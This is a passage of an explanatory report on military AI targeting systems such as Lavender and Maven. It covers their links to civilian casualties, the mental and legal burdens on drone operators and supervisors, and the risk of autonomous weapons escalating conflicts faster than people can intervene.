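The review has moved slowly. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a mistake. An official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. Members of Congress demanded the findings that same month, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In September, the Pentagon said the incident was still under investigation,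 but officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

Erfan also reports a United Nations view that the strike probably meets the legal definition of a war crime. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets, and comparing two pictures of a fixed building is one of the easiest precautions to take. To prove a crime, a prosecutor usually also has to show what particular people knew or chose to ignore. CNN's account of ignored warnings would therefore matter more in court than Bloomberg's account of misplaced trust.

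### Lavender and the errors commanders accept

In Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza, by contrast, the people in charge reportedly expected errors. Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender"* (2024), in the Israeli magazine +972, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the software scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants, and at one point it had marked as many as 37,000. The army approved it for general use after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that its classifications were correct about 90% of the time.

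One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man. If that was typical, spending longer on the same check would hardly have helped. It could show that the software had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked a policeman or somebody with the same name as a fighter.

An error rate of 10% would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no connection to an armed group. That figure could underestimate wrong attacks, because the sample reportedly tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and some people who work for Hamas are civilians.

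The Israeli military rejected the account. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the supposed system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both descriptions of the review may be true, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they saw people do. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the software scored people, and neither has published records that would settle it.

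Limits that commanders set in advance may have contributed more to the harm than hasty review did. One limit is the score at which a person becomes a target. Lowering it adds people to the list against whom the evidence is weaker. Another is the number of expected bystander deaths an officer may accept in a strike. Abraham's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, well above the limits in Israel's earlier wars. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces followed the law.

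An example with invented numbers shows how much the limits could matter. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, each of which kills five bystanders, and in 100 of them the target is a misidentified civilian. The strikes kill 5,100 civilians in total. A reviewer who caught every misidentification would save 600 of them, about 12%. A commander who halved the average number of bystanders killed per strike would save 2,500, without any improvement in the software or the review.

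On these numbers, the 20-second reviews that critics focus on are the smaller part of the problem. But the short reviews are hard to separate from the limits on civilian deaths. An army that has decided to accept one error in ten has little reason to require longer reviews, and a more careful reviewer might have noticed how many people were asleep in the house. The calculation also assumes that misidentified men live with as many people as real fighters do.

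Fixed limits also weaken the legal judgement that human approval is supposed to provide. An officer who checks only that the expected deaths are below 20 has not judged whether the harm from this particular attack would be excessive.

### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, during an American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle, which was about 300 metres away, near the village of Barisha. The strike killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian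 Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. But without Maven, the commander might never have known about the car or had to make a decision about it. A system that finds more objects also gives people more chances to misjudge them, often at night and with soldiers nearby who might be in danger.

Officials have confirmed that AI played a role in one other set of strikes that killed a civilian. After American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify targets. The military later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The officer's statement covered the operation as a whole, so it doesn't establish that Maven proposed the target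 of the strike that killed al-Rawi, or that anyone reviewed that target carelessly.

Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* reports that the United States may not record whether it used AI in individual strikes. If so, neither investigators nor the Pentagon could calculate whether strikes with AI kill more civilians than strikes without it.

### Did Maven make strikes in Somalia deadlier?

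Airwars tried to assess how civilians in Somalia were harmed despite human approval by comparing two periods. American special forces there began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars's records to compare the two years before and after that month. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

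| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to U.S. forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

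The first part could still be an effect of AI. Maven was meant to help the military find more targets faster, and striking more targets can kill more civilians even if each strike is as careful as before. The second part, the rise from one strike in seven to one in five, could easily be due to chance, because one in seven is only about nine of the 64 strikes.

The rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. As Brian Castner explained on Democracy Now!, American forces then needed only reasonable certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, rather than near certainty. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Either change could explain both the additional strikes and the additional deaths per strike.

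The rule change came nine months before Maven, so Airwars's "before" period includes nine months under the new rules. Comparing only those months with the following two years would keep the formal standard about the same, leaving the software as the main difference. But those nine months would include few strikes, and commanders may have needed some of that time to make full use of their new freedom. A comparison with a place that had loosened its rules but not yet received Maven would be better still, if one exists.

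The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries' forces operate in Somalia, so trackers may attribute someone else's strike to the United States. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths across the whole campaign, while the American military has confirmed five. The comparison between the periods before and after December 2017 would still hold if Airwars missed or misattributed strikes at about the same rate in both. But strikes may be reported more completely when a war draws more attention.

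The headline in The Intercept, which published the analysis with Airwars, suggests that AI caused the deaths, but the article acknowledges the other factors and says that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish without knowing which strikes used it. The data support the article's main conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. They are also consistent with Maven having reduced harm and looser rules having increased it by more.

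Manson reports that in new terrain with difficult conditions, Maven's first models correctly detected less than 30% of objects, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. An official who worked on Maven called the country "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars. If commanders chose Somalia as a testing ground because mistakes there would attract less attention, the same attitude could have made them less careful about strikes, whether or not they used the software.

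### Why coordinates don't show a water supply

Suppose a reviewer receives a proposal to strike an electrical substation. The screen shows its coordinates, its category and an estimate of how many people are in the blast radius. The substation is in a field and has two workers inside, so the expected civilian harm looks small. But it also powers the pumps that supply water to 200,000 people, and a hospital whose generator has fuel for two days.

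To judge how much a strike on a substation would harm civilians, a reviewer would need a map of the electrical network, the location of backup supplies, and an estimate of how soon engineers could replace the transformers. Studying the picture for longer wouldn't provide any of these. In wartime this information also changes from week to week, because a substation that was one of several may become the only one still working.

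Reviewers can each assess their own target correctly and still collectively cut off a city's water. Suppose any one of three substations can power the city's water pumps. Three reviewers each approve a strike on a different substation, correctly judging that the other two could keep the pumps running. All three strikes go ahead, and the pumps stop. Software that scores each target separately would miss this too. Someone has to consider the whole list, but an army that divides 1,000 targets among its reviewers may not have given anyone that job.

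Strikes on infrastructure can do far more damage than the blast itself. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft destroyed much of Iraq's power supply, which caused water and sewage treatment to fail. In a 1992 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Alberto Ascherio and colleagues estimated that more than 46,900 additional children under five died between January and August 1991. They thought the loss of electricity was probably responsible for epidemics of intestinal disease. But their estimate combines the effects of the war and trade sanctions, and the suppression of uprisings that spring also disrupted the country.

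Planners deliberately attacked the electrical system in that case, and AI played no part. The same is true of Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power grid. On 31 October 2022, a strike on an energy facility left about 80% of consumers in Kyiv without water, according to the city's mayor, Vitali Klitschko. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 did use AI, but the people who launched it had reportedly aimed it at a gas station.

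There appears to be no documented case of a reviewer approving a target-recommendation system's proposal to strike a power or water facility without realising what depended on it. This risk is so far a prediction based on how such systems present targets. At Minab, a medical clinic stood in the same complex as the school, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it was unclear whether anyone at the clinic was hurt.

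Human reviewers have missed a hospital even when they had its coordinates. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building that Taliban fighters had seized. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, said that the crew sent the coordinates to their headquarters just before firing. The headquarters had a list of places not to attack, which included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match. No AI was involved in choosing the target, and simple software that checked the coordinates against the list might have prevented the strike. Such a check would not have prevented the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because the embassy's address in the databases was three years out of date.

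## How are operators and supervisors harmed?

Keeping a person in control of a weapon also exposes them to harm. Enemy forces hunt drone crews near the front, and some crews who work far from it fall ill from what they see on their screens. Superiors or courts may blame either group for a machine's mistake.

### How a control link gives the crew away

A small radio-controlled drone has a short range, so its crew usually works within a few kilometres of the front. The crew's transmitter can also reveal their position. Two receivers some distance apart each measure the direction of the signal, and the crew is where the two lines cross. If a receiver 10 kilometres away gets the direction wrong by two degrees, its line misses the crew by about 350 metres. A reconnaissance drone can search an area that small for an antenna.

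Russia's Rubicon unit typically attacks drone teams and supply lines. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), it grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, and its standard detachments include teams that search for radio signals. Rubicon can detect operators up to 10 kilometres from the front, according to prm.ua's *The superiority of Ukrainian drones is under threat*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

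Other Russian units do the same. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes Russian forces systematically locating drone pilots and then attacking them with artillery, rockets, glide bombs and drones. One aim is to push the pilots back from the front, which shortens their drones' reach, so even strikes that miss can help Russia. RFE/RL's *Drone Attacks Even The Odds For Ukrainian Frontline Units* reports that Ukrainian crews also treat Russian drone operators as a priority target. A Ukrainian operator quoted in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) said pilots are targeted because they are harder to replace than drones.

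Estimates of the danger to drone crews vary widely. One Ukrainian brigade lost 70% of its drone pilots in a single week, according to DroneXL (2025), a trade publication summarising RFE/RL. The Cipher Brief gives the figure as "up to" 70%. Neither account names the brigade or says how many pilots it had, and "lost" may include the wounded. DroneXL (2026), summarising a profile in The Economist, reports a cumulative casualty rate of 1% in the unit of Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, although its teams work only 3 to 5 kilometres behind the front. Both figures could be right, because the first covers one brigade's worst week and the second covers a unit that critics say gets more money than others. The typical risk to a drone crew probably lies in between.

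Slow evacuation has made survivable wounds more dangerous. The Cipher Brief reports that evacuating a wounded soldier in Ukraine now takes one to three days, and that one man lost a leg to a shrapnel wound that doctors could easily have treated if he had reached them sooner.

### Moving the operator away or removing the operator

Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to take drone operators off the battlefield. According to The Cipher Brief, the near-term goal is to let them control drones from anywhere in the country, and the ultimate goal is full autonomy. Both would protect operators, but full autonomy would also remove their veto.

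Some crews already work from a distance. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes the Zozulia, an attack drone that a pilot can fly over satellite internet from a control room anywhere in Ukraine. The pilot can still call off an attack while the connection holds. But the soldiers who assemble and launch the drone remain within reach of Russian weapons. Russia also attacks antennas, satellite terminals and other equipment that keeps crews connected, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling*.

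Fibre-optic cables also let drone operators keep their veto, and they give off no radio signal for the enemy to trace. But the enemy can follow the cables themselves. Euromaidan Press' *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war* reports that Ukrainian forces try to follow Russian cables back to the pilots and kill them.

A drone that finds its own targets lets the crew switch off the transmitter and leave right after launch, but then nobody can stop the attack. The crew is in much less danger this way, though an enemy drone could still spot them on the drive to the launch site.

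Near a front, human review also endangers the crew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the link open leads to one operator's death for every 1,000 attacks. Over those attacks, the reviewer in the earlier model stops 50 wrong ones if the machine errs one time in ten, but only five if it errs one time in a hundred. Preventing five attacks on tree stumps and abandoned trucks doesn't justify an operator's death, but preventing even one attack on a family may, since armies do ask soldiers to take risks to spare civilians. The danger to crews is therefore a good argument for autonomy over empty trenches, but a much weaker one over a town.

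### Post-traumatic stress among drone crews

The largest study discussed here found less post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among drone operators than among other soldiers. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, analysed the records of 678,548 enlisted American soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 who had operated drones. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators and 6.87% of the others. After adjusting for age, combat deployments, aptitude scores and other differences, the operators' rate of new diagnoses was 34% lower (95% confidence interval 20% to 46%).

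The result is reassuring about these operators, but less so about people who kill by remote control. The army used its drones largely for reconnaissance, and about 42% of the operators had never deployed to combat. The comparison group was the whole enlisted army, including the infantry. Nelson and colleagues note that operators may have hidden symptoms to keep their jobs. Operators were 35% less likely to take the standard PTSD questionnaire, and the 178 who took it scored about the same as other soldiers after adjustment. The records covered each soldier for about two and a half years on average, so they miss illness that appeared later.

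Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 715 Air Force drone personnel who had all witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time, and 6.15% met the symptom criteria for PTSD, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019). The odds were higher for those who worked more than 50 hours a week, had seen more strikes that killed bystanders, or felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. An earlier survey by Chappelle's team found a rate of 4.3% among 1,084 Air Force drone operators. The difference doesn't establish that PTSD became more common, because the criteria had changed and the later survey left out people who had seen nothing traumatic.

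A 2023 literature review quoted in Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) found that drone crews had more psychiatric symptoms than the crews of manned aircraft. This doesn't contradict Nelson and colleagues, because drone operators may well be healthier than the average soldier but less healthy than the average pilot.

*The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found that average depression and anxiety scores among 41 Israeli drone operators were below the diagnostic cut-offs. Several operators could still have been seriously ill despite the low averages, and 41 people are too few to estimate how common serious illness is. The American defence bill passed in December 2025 ordered a broader study, which according to DefenseScoop (2025) would cover PTSD, depression, burnout and moral injury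 among operators and analysts.

### Exhaustion and moral injury

Exhaustion appears to be more common than PTSD. *Psychological and Spiritual Factors Affecting Well-Being Among Military Personnel* used questionnaires to sort 354 members of remote-combat crews into a healthy group and a distressed group, with 94 (26.6%) in the distressed group. The groups are statistical, so this percentage is not a rate of illness. The distressed group contained more image analysts and more pilots who fired weapons, while camera operators were more often in the healthy group. The strongest predictors of distress were a lack of meaning and feeling overextended at work.

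In another Air Force survey, 10.7% of drone operators reported high distress. They complained most about staff shortages, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours. Air Force drone pilots have a 32% higher risk of sleep disorders than people in other Air Force jobs. Some of this harm is avoidable, because a military can improve staffing and schedules more easily than it can make killing bearable. Tired operators are also less likely to notice that an attack is wrong, which puts people on the ground at risk.

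Moral injury is the lasting guilt, shame or anger that people can feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong. *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 370 people who worked with remotely piloted aircraft. Their moral injury was most strongly linked to events that involved non-combatants and events they felt responsible for. Exposure to combat on screen mattered about twice as much as support from colleagues and leaders, although good leaders seemed to reduce feelings of betrayal.

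Part of that link may come from how the survey measured moral injury. Its questionnaire was designed to record whether people had been exposed to things they considered wrong, so someone who has watched a strike kill a child will score higher almost by definition. The survey may also underestimate the harm, because the people most affected may already have left.

Drone crews watch the people they target more than outsiders might expect. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* describes American crews who monitor a person for long periods, watch the strike, and then examine the results. Ukrainian pilots of small drones may kill far more often. Terajima (2026) interviewed six former pilots for *'Never look at the face'*, one of whom estimated that he had killed around 130 people. Another, Mariia, called killing Russian soldiers "a joy" and described the excitement as a way of protecting herself.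 Two of the six thought the job was easier to bear than infantry service because the screen filters out the smell and the screams. Six people can't represent all pilots, and Peter Lee, a British professor who has studied drone crews, told Terajima that trauma may affect them years later.

One of the pilots, Dmytro Havinskyi, had a rule never to look at a soldier's face before killing him. The rule probably protected Havinskyi, but it could weaken human oversight, because an operator who avoids looking at people may miss that a man is badly wounded or trying to surrender.

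### Does it help if the machine chose the target?

Approving a machine's choice might be easier than making one's own. People in Skitka's flight experiments felt that the automated aid let them off-load responsibility, and Colon Rivera and colleagues linked feeling responsible, among other things, to moral injury. An Israeli intelligence officer who had used Lavender and had lost people in the attack of 7 October 2023 said in testimony published by The Guardian in April 2024, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

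There are also reasons to expect the opposite. In Chappelle's survey, people who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death had higher odds of PTSD symptoms, so dividing responsibility doesn't remove it. A machine that proposes more targets also involves each reviewer in more deaths. An operator who learns months later that a strike killed a family may find the decision harder to live with if it took 20 seconds than if it took a day of study.

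The relief may therefore come before the burden, but this is a guess. Neither Nelson and colleagues nor Colon Rivera and colleagues separated people who chose targets from people who approved a machine's proposals. To find out, researchers would need to follow both groups for years, including after they leave the military, and record how many strikes each person approved and what they later learned about the victims.

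### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the people who most directly supervise automated systems can end up taking the blame for behaviour they had little control over. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that they protect the system by absorbing the blame. Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents and the media coverage of them.

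An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, lists three groups in this position: the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner, and the safety driver of an Uber test car. The Uber case is the closest to supervising a weapon. In March 2018 the car, driving itself, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road but had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

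Vasquez was partly to blame, since someone watching the road could probably have braked in time. But Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly, and it had decided how the car would behave when she failed. "Limited control" ranges from that of a driver who could have braked to that of the Patriot officer, who didn't know that his order would fire a missile.

Military cases fit the idea less consistently.

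| Case | Deaths | What happened to those involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | 290 | The navy punished nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his period in command |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others |
| Hospital in Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | The U.S. military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges |
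| Flight 752 from Tehran, 2020 | 176 | An Iranian court sentenced the launcher's commander to 13 years in prison and nine others to between one and three years |
| Drone strike on a family in Kabul, 2021 | 10 | The Pentagon punished nobody |

Of the five cases, Iran's handling of Flight 752 comes closest to making an operator a scapegoat. The man who fired the missiles got by far the longest sentence, although senior officials had left the airspace open to airliners. But he had fired without permission, so he was partly responsible. In the American cases, the military mostly protected its operators, and after Kunduz it also punished people who ranked well above the gunship's crew. None of the five cases involved software choosing the target, so they can't show whether armies will treat the supervisors of autonomous weapons in the same way. But they suggest that operators are at least as likely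 to escape punishment as to become scapegoats, and their escape may be the worse outcome for the victims' families.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a crime. An operator commits a war crime by deliberately attacking civilians, or by launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. On the Red Sea destroyer, an operator who approves a strike on a fishing boat because the software labelled it hostile has made a mistake of fact and lacks the intent, but one who recognises the fishing crew and still approves the strike has committed a crime even though the software labelled the boat hostile.

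Carelessness is harder to prosecute. In its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness, but not mere negligence, was enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. National military law can go further. American soldiers, for example, can be court-martialed for negligently failing to do their duty.

Criminal law usually punishes a failure to act only if the person had a legal duty to act, so a supervisor who could have overruled the operator but did nothing is not automatically guilty. Supervisors who have real command over the operator have that duty, and the law treats them as commanders.

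Commanders can be guilty of a crime if they order it, for example by sending a weapon that they know can't recognise civilians to search a crowded town. They can also be guilty through command responsibility, if they knew or should have known about their forces' crimes and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Some people regard existing law as sufficient because "should have known" is a lower standard than intent. But command responsibility only covers crimes that subordinates commit. If the operator made an honest mistake and the weapon acted by itself, the commander can't be guilty this way, because no subordinate committed a crime and a weapon can't commit one.

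Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if an autonomous weapon kills unforeseeably while out of contact. He rejects the view that operators and commanders who deploy such a weapon remain liable for what it does. He wants enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

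He is right about unforeseeable deaths, but many deaths would be foreseeable. A commander who has read test reports showing that a weapon often mistakes tractors for tanks, and who sends it over farmland at harvest time, can't plausibly claim surprise. Existing law can hold that commander responsible if a prosecutor can prove what the commander knew. The law is hardest to apply when nobody knew enough. At Minab, if the account officials gave Bloomberg is right, the analyst, the planners and the staff who relied on Maven could each honestly deny intending to hit a school.

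The same gap exists for ordinary weapons, as Kunduz and Kabul show, but autonomy widens it. States can still owe compensation when no individual is guilty. Even where the law on commanders clearly applies, convictions are hard to get. The International Criminal Court's first conviction for command responsibility was of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. Appeal judges overturned it in 2018, partly because the trial court had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate his troops' crimes from another country. A commander far from a weapon that leaves no recording could make a similar argument. So command responsibility, though worth keeping, isn't enough by itself.

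### What makes it hard to refuse

Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but a strike that is probably a mistake is rarely clearly unlawful. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, and subordinates who disobey do so at their own risk. An operator whose job is to approve or refuse targets doesn't disobey anyone by refusing one, so the legal risk begins when a superior orders the strike despite the objection.

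Most of the pressure comes earlier and is less formal. "We were constantly being pressured: 'Bring us more targets,'" another Israeli intelligence officer said in the testimony that The Guardian published. According to DroneXL, Brovdi's unit in Ukraine has an explicit quota that requires soldiers to aim at people rather than equipment at least 30% of the time, and software records every strike. Nothing in the report suggests that his pilots attack people they should spare, and there may be plenty of lawful targets on an active front line. But a pilot who correctly holds back gets no credit in a system that counts verified kills.

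Refusing can also end a career. In January 2003, after suicide bombers killed 23 people in Tel Aviv, Israel planned to bomb a building in Gaza belonging to the Palestinian movement Fatah. *Rise and Kill First* (2018), by the journalist Ronen Bergman, describes how a young officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, was told to report when people were inside. He concluded that the aim was to kill whoever was there, so he withheld the information. The strike did not go ahead, and the army removed him from his post. Later that year, 27 Israeli reserve and former pilots announced that they would not join strikes on populated areas, and the air force grounded those who were still flying.

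These people objected to what their commanders wanted. An operator who doubts a machine has a different problem, because the doubt can be hard to explain. The screen shows a label and perhaps a percentage, while the operator may have only a sense that the men on a boat are moving like fishermen. A correct veto is also hard to prove, since nobody may ever learn who was on a boat that sailed away. If the boat attacks instead, people will know who spared it. On the Vincennes, the one officer who called out that the aircraft might be an airliner got a raised hand in reply.

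Unequal blame could distort an operator's decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superiors punish 1% of operators who approve a wrong attack and 20% of those who veto a correct one. An operator who cares only about avoiding punishment will veto an attack only when more than about 95% sure that it is wrong. If a wrong attack is 20 times as bad as vetoing a correct one, the operator should veto whenever the chance that the attack is wrong exceeds about 5%. Threatening operators with prison for wrong attacks would push them to veto more, but it would also give them a reason to veto correct attacks whenever they felt unsure, including shots at missiles heading for their own ship.

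## Can a failed human check start or widen a war?

A single wrong attack rarely starts a war. When an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark in 1987, the United States accepted Iraq's apology. The United States later shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, and neither country went to war over it. Each mistake ended after one attack, and governments had days to decide how to respond. An error is more dangerous if it happens again before anyone notices, or if the other side's response leads to more attacks. The severity then depends largely on how far the error spreads before someone stops it.

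### When every weapon makes the same mistake

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it. This harm depends on the weapon's warhead, targets, ammunition, range and speed of attack, and on how long people take to intervene.

He compares weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has chosen. The version of the Harpy he describes can search for more than two and a half hours but can hit only one target. A drone with several missiles could hit several targets. If it needs approval for each shot, its operator can stop after the first mistake, but an autonomous version could continue until it ran out of ammunition. The same sensor fault would therefore do the most harm in the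 autonomous drone.

Identical weapons also share faults. Scharre cites eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. He argues that an army should consider the damage that all the weapons of one type it has in operation could do together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software fault makes a drone attack a wrong target every five minutes on average, and that each drone carries four missiles.

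| | Wrong attacks if someone stops them after one minute | Wrong attacks if someone stops them after one hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One drone | 0.2 | 4 |
| 100 drones | 20 | 400 |

A hundred drones make five times as many wrong attacks in the first minute as one drone makes in an hour. Each drone uses up its missiles in about 20 minutes, so a stop order that arrives after half an hour makes almost no difference.

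Even a well-connected force can take minutes to intervene. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook friendly jets for missiles in December 2024, it fired at two of them within about a minute and targeted a third, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. It did not fire at the third. A legal officer in the strike group noticed that one supposed missile carried a friendly marking, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to the navy investigation reported in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. A weapon that kept firing two missiles a minute would have launched about ten in that time.

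Scharre thinks people are less prone than machines to mass failure because they make different mistakes. Suppose 100 operators each have a 1% chance of making one wrong attack each day. Suppose also that 100 identical drones share a fault that has a 1% chance each day of making every drone carry out one wrong attack. Both groups average one wrong attack a day. If the operators err independently, ten or more will make a wrong attack on the same day less than once in a million days. The drones will all make a wrong attack on one day in 100, on average, and none on the other days. A foreign government might accept an apology for one sunken boat, but it would probably not believe that 100 were sunk by accident.

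Scharre probably overstates how much people's mistakes differ, since the Patriot crews had all received the same training and the planners of the Minab strike all relied on the same outdated record.

His argument about stopping a failure is stronger. People approved or triggered both Patriot shootdowns in 2003, but they also kept the batteries from repeating them. The United States and its allies had 60 Patriot batteries and flew 41,000 sorties in the war, so a fully autonomous Patriot that kept mistaking aircraft for missiles could have shot down many more. However, the standby arrangement, which was part of the human correction, contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

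### When two automated forces respond to each other

A Harpy can't come back, so launching one is a decision to attack. An armed autonomous drone can patrol and return, so a government might send it over disputed waters during a crisis without intending to fire. Scharre points out that if the drone meets a warship that fits its target description, the software may determine whether hostilities begin. Even if it identifies the warship correctly, it could still make an attack that nobody wanted.

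Suppose the other side's drones respond automatically, and each side answers every attack with two of its own ten seconds later. One false detection leads to one attack, then two, then four, for a total of 127 after a minute. By the time a president is briefed five minutes later, the drones will probably have run out of ammunition. Each government's records may show its own side responding to an attack, so neither can easily tell that the fighting began with a sensor error.

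The exchange grows only if each attack provokes more than one reply on average. If each attack has a 50% chance of provoking a single reply, the fighting dies out after an average of two attacks. Speed doesn't make the exchange grow, but it takes away the time people would need to stop it. If the same doubling took a day per round, the two governments could talk before the second round.

Distance also gives people some time. A missile at twice the speed of sound takes about two and a half minutes to fly 100 kilometres, so forces can exchange fire every ten seconds only if they are very close together. Two and a half minutes is too short for governments to negotiate, but a commander might manage to stop a second salvo.

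CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the fear of such "flash wars". Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that many participants at United Nations talks in June 2026 warned that faster decisions make unintended escalation more likely. However, there appears to be no documented case of two automated forces escalating in this way. The F-16 pilot who destroyed a Patriot radar in 2003 was reacting to an automated system, but that exchange went no further.

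War games with people in charge can test part of the argument. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a game from the viewpoint of a player advising Xi Jinping in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. Ships and aircraft were gathering with unclear intentions, and the player feared that weakness would lose Taiwan and that aggression could start a world war. One player's account can convey the pressure on a supervisor, but it can't show how much automation adds to the danger. To measure that, researchers would need to run the same crisis many times with and without automated weapons. Games played by language models alone don't test human oversight, because they include nobody who can refuse a model's recommendation.

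### What stock-market crashes suggest

Automated systems have already reacted to one another in financial markets faster than people could follow. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. American regulators first concluded that one algorithm had sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell, and that high-frequency trading programs then drove prices down further. Scharre notes that others dispute this account. Prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and independent researchers point to several causes acting together.

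*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that opposing military AI systems could create similar feedback loops. This could happen without any system malfunctioning, because programs that each follow their instructions can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted.

An automatic pause helped to end the 2010 crash. The Chicago exchange stopped trading in a key contract for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to recover. Regulators later introduced more of these "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price falls too quickly. They limit sudden falls but do not prevent them, and more than 1,000 were triggered across several exchanges on one day in August 2015.

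A stock exchange can halt every trader at once, but in war, as Scharre puts it, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the 2010 crash, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. A force can still pause its own weapons, and Harvard's Belfer Center describes automated warning systems that can do this when they detect signs of risk. But a force that pauses alone is exposed to an enemy that keeps shooting, and an enemy that learns what triggers the pause can trigger it deliberately.

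### The Chinese ship

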